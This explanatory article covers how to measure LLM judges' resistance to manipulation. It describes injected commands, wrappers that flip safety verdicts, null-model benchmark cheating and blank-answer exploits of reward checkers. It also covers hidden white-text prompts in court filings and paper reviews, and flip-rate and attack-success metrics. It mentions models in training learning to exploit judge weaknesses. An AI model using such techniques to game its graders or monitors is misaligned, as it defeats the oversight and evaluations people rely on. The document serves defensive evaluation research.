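# Measuring how well LLM judges resist adversarial manipulation

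## What an LLM judge is and how it can be manipulated

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or classifies text, often the answer of another model. Developers turned to LLM judges because human experts are careful but slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics miss most of what makes an open-ended answer good. Those metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, cost almost nothing to run and count the words an answer shares with a reference text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the LLM judge as an attempt to combine the experts' attention to detail with the metrics' scale. But whoever writes the text usually has a stake in the verdict and may word the text to influence it. A judge is robust to the extent that such attempts fail.

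Gu and colleagues write the judging process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the submitted text, C is the context, P is the language model, E is the verdict, and ⊕ means joining x and C. Most of C is the judge prompt, which consists of the instructions and the layout used to present the text to the judge. A judge prompt that developers reuse, with slots for each new submission, is called a template. Most manipulation starts with the joining of x and C, because the model receives its instructions and the submission as one run of text, and only the layout and the model's training separate the instructions from the text to be graded.

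### Formats and uses

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score or a label. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers and picks the better one, or declares a tie if ties are allowed. A safe/unsafe label is also a pointwise verdict, but it is about harm rather than quality.

| Format | What the judge receives | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score | The question "What is the capital of Australia?", the answer "Sydney", and an instruction to rate accuracy from 1 to 10 | 1 |
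| Pairwise choice | The same question, answer A ("Sydney"), answer B ("Canberra"), and an instruction to name the better one | B |
| Safe/unsafe label | A request for help breaking into a neighbour's email account, a reply that declines, and an instruction to label the reply | Safe |

Benchmarks use both quality formats. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a model 805 instructions, and a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and its judge scores answers from 1 to 10. A judge can also serve as a reward model in training. Its verdict becomes the reward that the trained model learns to increase, so the judge's mistakes can affect how that model behaves.

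LLM judges are used in safety screening in two ways. Some check the messages going into or out of a chatbot and block harmful ones. Others grade the results of safety tests by counting how many harmful requests the tested model complied with, and published figures on how easily models break their rules are often based on those counts.

Document review is the most loosely defined of the four uses. It includes exam marking, help with academic peer review, and tools that summarise or analyse a file for a human who then decides. According to Marques, in *Prompt injection*, all of Brazil's labour courts use a system called Galileu, which helps judges and their staff draft rulings. Galileu is an LLM judge only in a broad sense, since it drafts rather than grades, but it is exposed to the same kind of attack because it reads documents written by people who want to win their case.

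### What the attacker controls

Most robustness tests assume what *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls a content-author attack. The attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a student handing in an exam or a developer entering a model on a leaderboard. They can put anything in the submission, including instructions to the judge. They cannot tamper with data on its way to the judge or change the judge's prompt or weights (the numbers set during training), which are controlled by whoever runs the evaluation. In pairwise judging, the attacker also cannot see the rival answer, so they cannot tailor the attack to its weak points.

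Familiar security tools such as digital signatures and encryption do not stop content-author attacks. A signature proves that a document comes from its stated author and has not changed since signing, and encryption stops outsiders from reading it in transit. In a content-author attack, the stated author did write the document and it arrives intact, so it passes every check, but the text manipulates the judge that interprets it.

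Within these limits attackers differ a good deal in what they know. With white-box access an attacker can read the judge's weights and calculate which changes of wording raise the score. With black-box access the attacker sees only the judge's outputs. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, who ran eight safety systems through the same attacks, grade the attacker's knowledge more finely, in three levels:

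- the attacker sees only the final decision;
- the attacker also knows the questions the judge has to answer;
- the attacker buys access to the judge and improves the text offline before using it.

They treat the middle level as the realistic default because TypeSafe AI, the vendor of one of the eight systems, publishes its recommended questions. The third level is also plausible, since that vendor charges only $0.042 per million input tokens (word fragments).

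### Error, bias and manipulation

Judges also make ordinary errors, which are wrong verdicts on text that no one has tailored to the judge. In a phishing test with no attack added, Li, Huang and colleagues found that TypeSafe AI's judge, Jev, caught 62% of the phishing emails, while three GLM models caught 77–81%. The missed emails lower these judges' accuracy but provide little evidence of how well they would resist an attack.

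Bias is a consistent preference for some feature that should not affect the verdict. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, list the best-documented biases, which favour answers in a certain position, long answers, and answers the judge wrote itself. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites evidence that judges put completeness, politeness and formatting ahead of factual correctness or safety. An honest writer who is long-winded can benefit from a length bias without trying to manipulate the judge.

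An attacker manipulates an LLM judge by choosing text for its effect on the judge. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) divides such attacks into two kinds. An instruction attack places a command in the submission to control the verdict, which security researchers call prompt injection. A content attack shifts the verdict without a command, through the content and context of what the judge reads, often by exploiting a bias or blind spot the judge already had.

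Content attacks deserve at least as much attention as commands. When Zhou and colleagues put a short refusal in front of otherwise unchanged harmful replies, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%. Fixed text placed before or after an unchanged answer is called a wrapper. Direct commands have become much less effective in at least one setting. In the moderation test by Li, Huang and colleagues, direct instructions and self-justifying claims got past at most 6% of any system's blocks, and telling the judge to ignore its question never worked.

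The same test shows how hard it can be to say what counts as manipulation. GPT-6 Astra, a current OpenAI model, let through 56% of the messages it had blocked once the researchers added a sentence asking only why someone might make the harmful request. The researchers concede that letting such a message through is not necessarily a mistake, because a question about motives may be harmless even when the request it refers to is not. A tester can call a changed verdict a successful manipulation only if they know that the right verdict stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues ensure this by keeping every word of the reply. They grant that a critic could still dispute the wrappers that add a new claim, and they report those separately from wrappers that change only the tone.

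The text of an answer isn't enough to tell whether a case is error or manipulation. TechTalks' *LLM-as-a-judge easily fooled by a single token, study finds* (2025) reports on judges that serve as reward models by checking answers for correctness. One specialised checker accepted a blank space as correct 66.8% of the time on a set of mathematics problems, and answers containing only punctuation fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time. Accepting a blank from a crashed program is ordinary error, but if a model in training increasingly submits blanks because they earn reward, it is exploiting the same weakness, even if no human planned it.

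### From learned phrases to empty answers

Research on deliberate manipulation took shape in 2024. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) showed that short learned phrases inflate scores, even from judges that weren't used to learn them. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model needs to answer at all, using "null models", programs that ignore the question and always return the same text. The attacker could query the judge but could not read its weights or see the benchmark's questions.

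Fixed replies containing self-praise or a request for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The reply that worked imitated the layout of the benchmark's own template. The judge, GPT-4-1106-preview, treated the imitation as part of its instructions and compared two empty answers supplied in the reply instead of the real ones. The researchers wrote the reply so that it won whether the judge read it first or second.

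This handwritten version reached a 76.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Zheng and colleagues then added a prefix, which they found by trying random changes and keeping those that helped on a separate, public set of questions. The table compares the final results with those of the best verified models of the time.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
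| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The AlpacaEval figure is length-controlled, which means that the benchmark corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The null model's text was short, so the correction raised its win rate by almost ten points, from 76.9%. All of these numbers come from one judge of the GPT-4 generation, and a current model may well resist this text. They still show that a high place on a leaderboard does not by itself prove that a model answered anything.

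Attacks have multiplied since, and by 2025 Li, Xu and colleagues had gathered 15 of them in one test framework, RobustJudge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. It screened 863 works and selected 45, of which eight study attacks on a judge; most of the rest use judges as tools for some other security task. The survey separates attacks at inference time, when the finished judge reads a submission, from attacks at training time, when someone plants bad examples in the judge's training data or tampers with the grading rubric. Attacks by content authors all happen at inference time. In one study that the survey covers, attackers who could reach the judge's own instructions succeeded more often than content authors, by 15 percentage points on average, so a judge that resists content authors may not resist an insider. The survey took mainly papers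 from top-ranked journals and conferences, and it does not include the null-model study.

### Hidden instructions in court filings

People have also tried to manipulate AI systems outside the laboratory, including several who did so in court in 2026. On 12 May, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers whose petition contained an instruction to AI systems. The lawyers had written it in white text on a white background, and the court's AI tool, Galileu, flagged it (Tom's Hardware, *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*). An article published by OAB-MT, the bar association of the state of Mato Grosso, calls the ruling Brazil's first public precedent of its kind. Sofia (2026), in *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial*, puts the fine at R$84,000, about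 a tenth of the sum at stake, and reports that a US court has since cited the case.

The court treated the hidden text as an attempt to manipulate its own AI. But the text asked for a superficial reply to the petition that did not challenge its documents. Replying to a petition is the defendant's job, so the opposing lawyer's drafting tool was at least as plausible a target. The defendant never answered the suit, so there was little for the instruction to affect. The signature let the court identify whom to fine, but it did not keep the hidden text out.

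Brazil's Supreme Court saw its first case of hidden text in a filing in September. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, reports that two justices voted to fine a lawyer R$3,242 for the concealed passages, a tactic he admitted using. Much of the text was argument, with more than 400 words in favour of the lawyer's position and the outcome he wanted, so it resembles a content attack as much as a command. Ferreira Júnior (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado por incluir comando oculto em petição*, reports that days later one of the two justices, Alexandre de Moraes, fined a lawyer over a hidden command that the court's own system had detected.

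Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that a man representing himself in a Connecticut court case hid instructions in a filing in three-point white type. The court used no AI to review filings, and a person working there found the text after noticing odd white space on the page. The plaintiff called the text an audit of the court's systems and argued that nobody would ever discover it if the court did not use AI to review filings.

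Brazilian authorities have begun to respond. In a technical note, the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts classes hidden prompts as a deliberate form of manipulation and a new kind of bad-faith litigation (CIJMG, 2026). The National Council of Justice proposes measures to prevent, detect and audit these attacks in courts nationwide in its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (CNJ, 2026).

None of these reports describes a ruling that hidden text changed. The Connecticut judge said his court does not process documents with AI, and Cristiano Zanin, the other Supreme Court justice in the September case, said he does not use it in his analysis. But a manipulation that worked unnoticed would not have been reported, so the known attempts don't show how often people try this or how often they succeed. To measure how often manipulation succeeds, someone has to run an LLM judge on the same submission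 with and without it and compare the verdicts. The result shows only how much an attacker with a particular level of access and effort can move that judge under that prompt.

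## Choosing test answers that show when the judge is wrong

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and a judge gives the answer "Sydney" 1 out of 10 for accuracy and a revised version 8. The judge was right to raise the score if the revision names Canberra, but wrong if it still names Sydney and only adds a claim that the writer is an expert. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to know the right verdict both before and after the manipulation.

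Researchers use three main methods to tell when the judge is wrong. They start with answers so poor that a high mark must be a mistake, add text around an unchanged answer, or let the attack change anything and measure how much the content changed. Many studies combine these methods because each has gaps.

### Starting from answers known to be bad

Li, Xu and colleagues built their RobustJudge framework on 2,088 test items. The largest group is 600 translations, and the rest cover summaries, code, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and professional knowledge. Each item comes with a reference answer from an existing dataset. The researchers had a small open model, OpenChat-3.5, write a deliberately poor answer to each item and checked by hand that it had the intended defects. In pointwise judging, the poor answer should get a low score, and in pairwise judging, it should lose to the reference.

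This settles the right verdict in advance, but only roughly, because "low" covers a range of scores. A judge that moves from 2 to 4 after an attack has still given a low score, and Li, Xu and colleagues point out that a higher score need not change any decision. The pairwise test is also fairly easy for the judge, because the poor answer is much worse than the reference. An attacker whose answer is almost good enough has to sway the judge much less. OpenChat-3.5 both wrote the poor answers and served as one of the judges, so in part of the test it graded its own work.

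A bigger problem is that the attack may improve the answer. Some of the attacks in RobustJudge rewrite the whole response, which may turn a bad translation into a better one.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, avoid this by deliberately constructing wrong answers. They study judges that compare a solution, usually to a mathematics problem, with a reference answer and reply yes or no. In one test, they took the reference answer to a different question, skipping cases where the two answers matched. They put this wrong answer in an ordinary closing sentence and added a short string at the end. In two controls, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers without the string and at least 96.3% of correct answers. These results show that the judges could do the task, so mistakes made with the string present are easier to attribute to it.

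In their main test, the string replaced the whole answer, so the response contained no solution. At least one of these strings fooled Qwen2.5-7B on 79% to nearly 100% of questions, depending on the dataset. When strings followed a wrong answer instead, the average was 3.5%. The second test used fewer questions and a smaller pool of strings for this judge, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from sampling alone. Replacement is a reasonable test for a judge that rewards a model in training, since such a model can end up submitting almost anything. Appending is closer to what happens when a student hands in a wrong solution with something added.

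A test set made up only of bad answers also fails to catch a judge that rejects everything. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, therefore generate two kinds of test item. The first kind makes changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as extra blank lines or different wording. In the second kind, a model rewrites the answer so that it clearly breaks the grading rules. The verdict should then change, so a judge that always gives the same verdict fails these items.

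### Leaving the answer unchanged

The cleanest way to keep the right verdict fixed is to leave the answer unchanged and add text around it. Zhou and colleagues took 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of replies that models gave to harmful requests. Half of the replies complied and half refused, and the set was balanced across four models and ten categories of harm. The researchers applied six wrappers to the replies that complied, to make them sound safe, and three to the refusals, to make them sound dangerous. This produced 2,700 wrapped replies. A byte-by-byte comparison confirmed that each one still contained the full original, so nobody had to decide whether a paraphrase had kept the meaning.

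*VIABLE* (2026) tests judges that assess AI help for visually impaired people. It plants a failure in each answer, so the answer is known to be bad, and then appends a short cue, such as a request to select that answer. Two annotators checked 100 samples and confirmed that the cue had not changed the content.

However, adding text around an unchanged body can still change what the message as a whole asserts, as when a refusal precedes a set of harmful instructions. Five of the nine wrappers add only tone, such as a disclaimer, ethical hedging or a closing lecture. The other four add a claim, for example that the material is for a university course.

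Such a claim, if true, might change the right verdict. Zhou and colleagues respond that the judge only has to decide whether the reply contains usable harmful content, and that it plainly still does. This is convincing for the judges whose prompt spelled out that rule, but less so for Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that received no such prompt and applied its built-in policy. The dispute matters because, on the two judges most affected by the wrappers, the claim-adding group flipped about three times as many verdicts as the tone-only group, whose smaller effect is much harder to dispute.

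Zhou and colleagues treat the flips from one claim-adding wrapper as their weakest evidence. The wrapper adds a mention of dangerous topics before a refusal, and these topics were sometimes unrelated to the original request. It also caused the only disagreement between the two people who checked the data.

Wrappers also cover only some of the possible attacks. A content author can rewrite the answer itself, which makes a byte comparison useless.

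### Measuring how far the content moved

If an attack rewrites the answer, a person or a model has to check whether the new version deserves the same verdict. Dev and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write their variations, Gemini 3 Pro to check them, and a person to accept, edit or reject each one. The reviewer changed nothing in three of their four benchmarks. The fourth, AgentHarm, consists of long records of an AI agent at work. The reviewer had to edit 14 of the 16 records that a model had altered to break the rules, mainly because that model's safety training interfered. Only 2 of the 16 alterations meant to make a record follow the rules needed editing.

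Even a faithful paraphrase can change the right verdict. PERSUADE, one of the benchmarks, contains school essays that graders mark for writing quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only four of ten paraphrased essays. But a paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the writing, so some of the scores counted as wrong may have been fair.

Li, Xu and colleagues automate the check. They measure how similar the answer is to the reference before and after the attack, then subtract any change in similarity from the change in the judge's score. For translations and summaries they use BLEURT, a trained model that scores how closely two texts match in meaning. For code they use CodeBLEU, which adds comparisons of program structure and data flow to BLEU's word matching.

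They also compared both measures with human judgments. On 200 hand-picked outputs, BLEURT scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.868 with human ratings of correctness, meaning the two ranked the outputs in a similar order (1 would be identical). For CodeBLEU, they checked whether changing an answer had the same effect on the score as on human opinion (down, up or unchanged).

| Pairs of code answers, before and after modification | CodeBLEU agreed with people |
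|---|---|
| The modified code worked less well | 44 of 53 (83.0%) |
| The modification did severe damage | 38 of 42 (90.5%) |
| The modification did severe damage to fully correct code | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| The main code was intact and worked as well as before | 87 of 113 (77.0%) |

The last row matters most for robustness tests because many attacks add text without changing the main code. In 26 of those 113 pairs, the CodeBLEU score indicated a change in quality that people did not see. Subtracting a false drop in the score makes the attack look more successful than it was, while subtracting a false rise hides some of the manipulation.

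Work on the measures themselves gives more reason for caution. *CodeBLEU* (2020), which introduced the code measure, reported correlations of about 0.97 to 0.98 with human scores on three tasks. But *CodeBERTScore* (2023) compared CodeBLEU scores with whether programs worked and found correlations between 0.18 and 0.50, depending on the programming language and the type of correlation. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) checked code that ChatGPT wrote with the study's best prompts. Only 31 of 100 programs written from a description did the same thing as the reference program, compared with 59 of 100 translated from another programming language. CodeBLEU can pick up serious damage, but it can't establish that two programs are equally good. Running the programs on test inputs gives better evidence where possible, and Li, Xu and colleagues recommend checks of this kind.

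BLEURT can score translations too high or too low. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) describes a translation system trained to get high BLEURT scores. The system ended up producing much the same few sentences whatever the source text said, and those sentences still scored well. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that some metrics marked altered translations down significantly more than people did. A correlation of 0.868 across a varied sample doesn't rule out either error on the answers that an attack produces.

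Li, Xu and colleagues check some tasks more directly. For mathematics, they compare the final answer with the correct one, and for logic puzzles they apply fixed rules. Where they have no reliable check, they assume that the content did not change. They call this conservative, but if the attack happened to correct the answer, a justified rise in score will look like manipulation. Their pairwise test has a similar weakness because it doesn't adjust for changes in content and relies on the attacked answer staying worse than the reference.

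### Auditing labels and flips by hand

All three methods depend on correct labels, but most large test sets get their labels from software. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how inaccurate such labels can be when the texts come from attacks. It collected 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had marked as harmful, and people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. It did not check replies that the judge had marked as safe, so the figures leave out any harmful replies the judge missed.

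A vote among several judges would not have solved the problem. For some types of request, four other judges agreed almost unanimously, but their verdicts contradicted the human labels. Judges can make the same mistakes, so a tester who uses a panel of them to label the test set may build those mistakes into the labels.

Human labels need a stated rule too. The annotators in that study marked a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. With the main judge prompt Zhou and colleagues used, the judge decides whether the reply gives usable help. Malicious code that doesn't run is harmful under the annotators' rule and arguably safe under the prompt, so the same verdict could be right in one study and wrong in the other.

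The labels from JailbreakBench also came from a classifier, so Zhou and colleagues had people check a sample of 100 flips and 45 controls. The reviewers confirmed that 90 of the flips were judge errors. The other 10 were replies that the benchmark listed as refusals but that contained usable harmful content, often as role-play. The judge's first verdict of "safe" was wrong for these replies, and the wrapper changed it to the correct one.

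The 90% is an average over two types of flip. The checkers confirmed all 44 flips in which a harmful reply came to be judged safe, and all of the doubtful cases were among the 56 flips on refusals. About half of the 100 flips came from a simple keyword matcher that the study included for comparison, so the audit covers fewer mistakes by LLM judges than its size suggests. The audit was also not very independent, because one author labelled all 145 items and the second checker was a graduate student from the same lab. The student checked 40 items without knowing the hypothesis or which items were flips, and the two agreed almost completely on those.

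Li, Wu and Liu audited every flip in one of their tests, and the result depends heavily on what counts as an error. They had retrained three judges to resist their attack and then looked for new strings that would still get a wrong answer accepted. Two of the judges never gave way. The third, based on Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 18 of 685 attempts:

- In 15 cases the string included a made-up reference answer, and the judge compared the submission with that instead of the real one.
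- In one case the string was the correct formula with different spacing, so the judge was right.
- In two cases the judge accepted a wrong answer without any such trick. One had a wrong coefficient, and the other gave a lower-case "d" where the reference had a capital.

Li, Wu and Liu count only the last two as genuine errors, a rate of 0.29%. They regard the made-up references as a separate type of attack that needs a different defence. That is fair for measuring their own defence, but a measure of how often text in a submission can mislead this judge should include the made-up references. Adding those 15 brings the total to 17 wrong verdicts, or 2.5% of attempts. The lower-case "d" is debatable, since many teachers would accept it.

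A search against another judge, Omni-Judge, needed a much larger correction. It found 526 strings that seemed to flip verdicts, but 491 of them contained the correct answer to at least one of the 50 test questions, so accepting them could be correct. Removing those left 35 strings, each of which worked on a single question. The search had built its strings from the judge's predictions of what a student might write, so it often produced plausible answers, some of which were right. The filter may also have removed some real flips, because it looked for the correct answer anywhere in the string. If the answer is 2, for example, a string that says 12 also matches.

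These cases arise because wrong labels and answers that turned out to be correct can change verdicts too, so a search for changed verdicts collects them along with judge errors. Flipped verdicts are therefore the data that most needs checking by hand. If there are too many to read, a random sample is enough, provided that it includes some items that didn't flip and that the checkers don't know which items flipped.

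### What to record for each item

A usable test set records four things for each item. The example in the table is a harmful reply with a disclaimer in front.

| Record | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct verdict, with the rule behind it | Unsafe, because the reply gives usable instructions | Two testers can read the same flip differently |
| The source of that verdict | Two people who did not know the hypothesis | Label errors look like judge errors |
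| The clean verdict of each judge | Judge A: unsafe. Judge B: safe | Ordinary errors look like manipulation |
| Evidence that the quality stayed the same | The reply is identical byte for byte, and the disclaimer adds no claim | Justified changes look like manipulation |

Testers have to collect clean verdicts from every judge they add, because judges make different mistakes even without a wrapper. Of the 300 harmful replies that Zhou and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini got 291 right before any wrapper was added, and Llama Guard 4 got 277. Only those replies can show a wrapper turning a right verdict into a wrong one. On the others, a wrapper can correct the judge's mistake. When the researchers added a moralising ending to the harmful replies, Llama Guard 4 correctly marked as unsafe 16 replies it had previously missed, and it made no new mistakes. A tester who counted every changed verdict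 would have wrongly reported those 16 corrections as successful attacks.

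## Measuring flips, score inflation and attack success

Researchers have several ways to reduce a judge's verdicts before and after a manipulation to a single number, and the method they choose can determine which of two judges looks more robust.

### The same attack on two judges

Judges X and Y both give 100 bad answers a score of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 6 is a pass. An attack raises judge X's score to 4 for 80 of the answers and judge Y's score to 9 for 20 of them. The remaining scores stay at 3, and none of the answers is any better than before.

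| Measure | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers raised | 80% | 20% |
| Mean score inflation | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Bad answers that now pass | 0% | 20% |

Judge Y looks far more robust by the share of answers raised, but judge X does by the other two measures. The comparison also depends on the details of the test. If the attack had raised only 10 answers on judge Y, mean inflation would be 0.6 points, less than on judge X, but ten bad answers would still pass. If all the answers had started at 5, the one-point rise on judge X would have brought 80 of them to the pass mark.

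The ranking of real judges can also depend on the measure. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 conference papers, once as submitted and once with a hidden instruction to give a positive review. For each model, they counted how many of the papers it had originally scored below 8 got a higher score with the instruction, and how many reached 8. Among these papers from NeurIPS 2022, GPT-5.4-mini gave higher scores to 22.1% and GPT-5-mini to 20.2%. But GPT-5.4-mini raised none of them to 8, while GPT-5-mini raised 8.0% of them to that score.

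The grading scale affects such comparisons too. For NeurIPS, the models could give any whole number from 1 to 10, but for another conference, ICLR, they could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. Raising a paper's score one step from 6 therefore gives it a 7 on the NeurIPS scale but an 8 on the ICLR scale. In both sets of ICLR papers, every low-scoring paper whose score GPT-4o-mini raised also reached 8.

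### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of correct verdicts that a manipulation makes wrong:

flip rate = correct clean verdicts that become wrong ÷ all correct clean verdicts

Zhou and colleagues compute the rate separately for harmful replies and refusals. For harmful replies, it is the probability that the judge labels the wrapped reply safe, given that it correctly labelled the bare reply unsafe. For refusals, it is the probability that wrapping the reply changes a correct "safe" label to "unsafe".

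Their result for GPT-4o-mini shows what the denominator does. With a short refusal in front of the 300 harmful replies, 58 of the judge's 291 correct verdicts changed to safe, and 2 of its 9 wrong verdicts became right. The same data give three figures:

- 58 ÷ 291 = 19.9%, the flip rate;
- 58 ÷ 300 = 19.3%, the share of all harmful replies that newly got through;
- (58 − 2) ÷ 300 = 18.7 percentage points, the net change in the share labelled safe.

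They are close because the judge was accurate to begin with. If it had judged only 150 of the replies correctly, the same 58 flips would have given a flip rate of 38.7%.

The denominator therefore differs between judges, which can make comparisons misleading. In the test by Li, Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini originally scored only 28.0% of the NeurIPS papers below 8. The hidden instruction raised 94.1% of those to 8 or higher, or about 26% of all the papers. Gemini-3-Flash originally scored 44.3% below 8, and 65.4% of those rose to 8 or higher, or about 29% of all the papers. GPT-4o-mini looks much easier to manipulate when only the papers it originally scored below 8 are counted, but the attack changed slightly more outcomes overall with Gemini-3-Flash. With Llama-3.3-70B, the attack raised every paper originally scored below 8 to 8 or higher, but there were only about 20 of them.

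Their condition is also weaker than the flip rate's, because it requires the clean score to be low rather than correct. The conference had accepted about half of the NeurIPS papers in the sample, so some rises to 8 may have corrected a score that was too low.

When a test includes several attacks, a report should give the rate for each one, or at least the highest, because the average can be far below the rate for the most effective attack. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate averages about 5% over the six wrappers that make a harmful reply sound safe, but an attacker who knows which wrapper works best gets 19.9%. In the same study, eight of the nine wrappers never fooled the simple keyword matcher, but the ninth fooled it on all 287 refusals that it had labelled correctly.

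### False positive rate

Some judges only say whether an answer is correct. For them the natural measure is the false positive rate:

false positive rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

This measure needs no clean verdict, so it is useful when the attack replaces the whole answer and leaves nothing to compare with. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the blank-space results that TechTalks reported, tested judges with ten such replies. They included a blank space, punctuation marks and phrases that usually open a solution, such as the word "Solution" in four languages.

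When an attack only adds something to a wrong answer, the tester also needs to measure the rate for the same answer without the addition, as Li, Wu and Liu did in their control.

The table shows two ways to combine the ten replies, using Zhao and colleagues' results on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Mean over ten replies | Most effective reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| General-Verifier, a specialised checker | 4.6% | 26.7% |
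| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

General-Verifier is more than twice as robust as GPT-4o on average, but the most effective reply fools both about equally often. Claude 4 and o1 switch order between the two measures, although the gap between them is tiny.

Li, Wu and Liu use a third method, which counts an attack on a question as successful if any string in their collection fools the judge. By that measure, the false positive rate was above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The method suits an attacker who can try many strings, but the rate grows with the size of the collection. If each string fooled a judge on 5% of questions, independently of the others, at least one of 50 strings would succeed on 92% of them. The rate therefore means little unless the number of strings is reported with it.

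### Mean score inflation

For judges that give scores, the simplest measure is the average rise. With sᵢ for the clean score of answer i, s′ᵢ for its score after the attack and N for the number of answers:

mean score inflation = (1/N) Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ)

A small average change in score can hide large changes in both directions. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested four systems for reviewing papers on 50 rejected manuscripts with hidden text. The researchers' own system, MLR, had the smallest average score increase, only 0.26 points on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation of the change was 1.85 points, seven times the average. MLR detected the hidden text in 8 of the 50 cases and treated most of those as severe ethical violations. If a hypothetical system raised 42 papers by one point and cut the other 8 by five points as punishment, mean inflation would be 0.04 points, even though the attack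 had worked on 84% of the papers. Despite MLR's small average, the researchers concluded from reading the reviews that the hidden text strongly influenced all four systems.

The average rise also depends on how much of the scale a judge uses. Scores from AgentReview, another of the four systems, rose by only 0.43 points, which the researchers attributed to its scoring nearly everything between 4 and 6. Its clean scores had a standard deviation of 0.36 points, so the rise was about 1.2 standard deviations. Scores from a third system, AI Reviewer, rose by 1.32 points, but its clean scores were more spread out, so the rise was about 1.1 standard deviations. If the scores are used to rank papers, the two systems are about equally easy to manipulate, even though AI Reviewer's scores rose about three times as much.

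### Subtracting changes in content

RobustJudge, the framework by Li, Xu and colleagues, has three measures for scored answers, and two of them correct for changes in content. The content score comes from checks such as BLEURT. The score difference rate (SDR) is mean inflation multiplied by 0.1, which puts a ten-point scale on roughly the same range as the content score. The improved version (iSDR) then subtracts the change in the content score, written here as qᵢ before the attack and q′ᵢ after it:

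iSDR = (1/N) Σ [0.1 × (s′ᵢ − sᵢ) − (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)]

Suppose an attack raises a translation's score from 3 to 5, a rise of 0.2 after normalization, and its content score from 0.40 to 0.50. The content accounts for 0.1 of the rise, so iSDR is the remaining 0.1. The third measure is the pointwise attack success rate (ASR), the share of answers whose own iSDR is above zero. In the example of judges X and Y, where the content did not change, X has an iSDR of 0.08 and an ASR of 80%, while Y has an iSDR of 0.12 and an ASR of 20%.

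The ASR has a serious flaw because its cut-off is zero. Suppose the judge's score stays the same while the content score falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Then iSDR = 0 − (0.55 − 0.60) = +0.05, and the case counts as a successful attack. This is partly reasonable, since the answer got worse and the judge did not lower its score. But the judge gives whole-number scores, so the smallest deduction it can make is 0.1, and even a perfect judge could not have matched the 0.05 drop exactly.

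A judge that gives every answer a 3 therefore has an ASR equal to the share of answers whose content score fell. If the attack lowers the content score as often as it raises it, the ASR is 50%, even though no attack can change this judge's scores.

The formula gives an even stranger result for one of RobustJudge's 15 attacks, which replaces the answer with an empty one. Suppose the judge gives a poor translation a 3 and the empty version a 1, the lowest possible score. If the content score falls from 0.40 to zero, iSDR is −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2, so the attack counts as a success even though the judge lowered the score.

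The subtraction assumes that a change of 0.1 in the content score is worth exactly one point from the judge, but Li, Xu and colleagues did not test this. The Spearman correlation between BLEURT and human ratings compares only how the two rank the answers, so it does not show that equal steps on one scale match equal steps on the other. Where they have no reliable content check, they assume the content did not change, so the content term disappears and ASR becomes the share of answers whose score rose. An average of ASR over several tasks therefore mixes two different quantities.

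These flaws make some of the published figures hard to interpret. GPT-5 has a mean ASR of 82.82% but a mean iSDR of only 0.1184, or about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. Li, Xu and colleagues take this to mean that attacks often alter GPT-5's decisions while usually changing its scores only a little, but ASR doesn't measure decisions, and the 82.82% may include answers whose score never rose. A tester could avoid most of the problem by counting a success only when the judge's own score rises and iSDR is above a stated minimum, such as 0.1, and by reporting SDR alongside iSDR.

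### Success in pairwise judging

In RobustJudge's pairwise test, the judge compares the attacked answer with the reference twice, once in each order. The pairwise attack success rate is the share of all these comparisons in which it fails to choose the reference:

P-ASR = (failures with the reference first + failures with the reference second) ÷ 2N

This formula doesn't use the judge's clean verdicts. If a judge gives contradictory verdicts on 30 of 100 pairs when the order changes, and is right in both orders on the other 70, each of the 30 pairs contributes one failure. Its P-ASR is therefore 30 ÷ 200 = 15% before any attack. A judge that always picks the first answer has a P-ASR of 50%.

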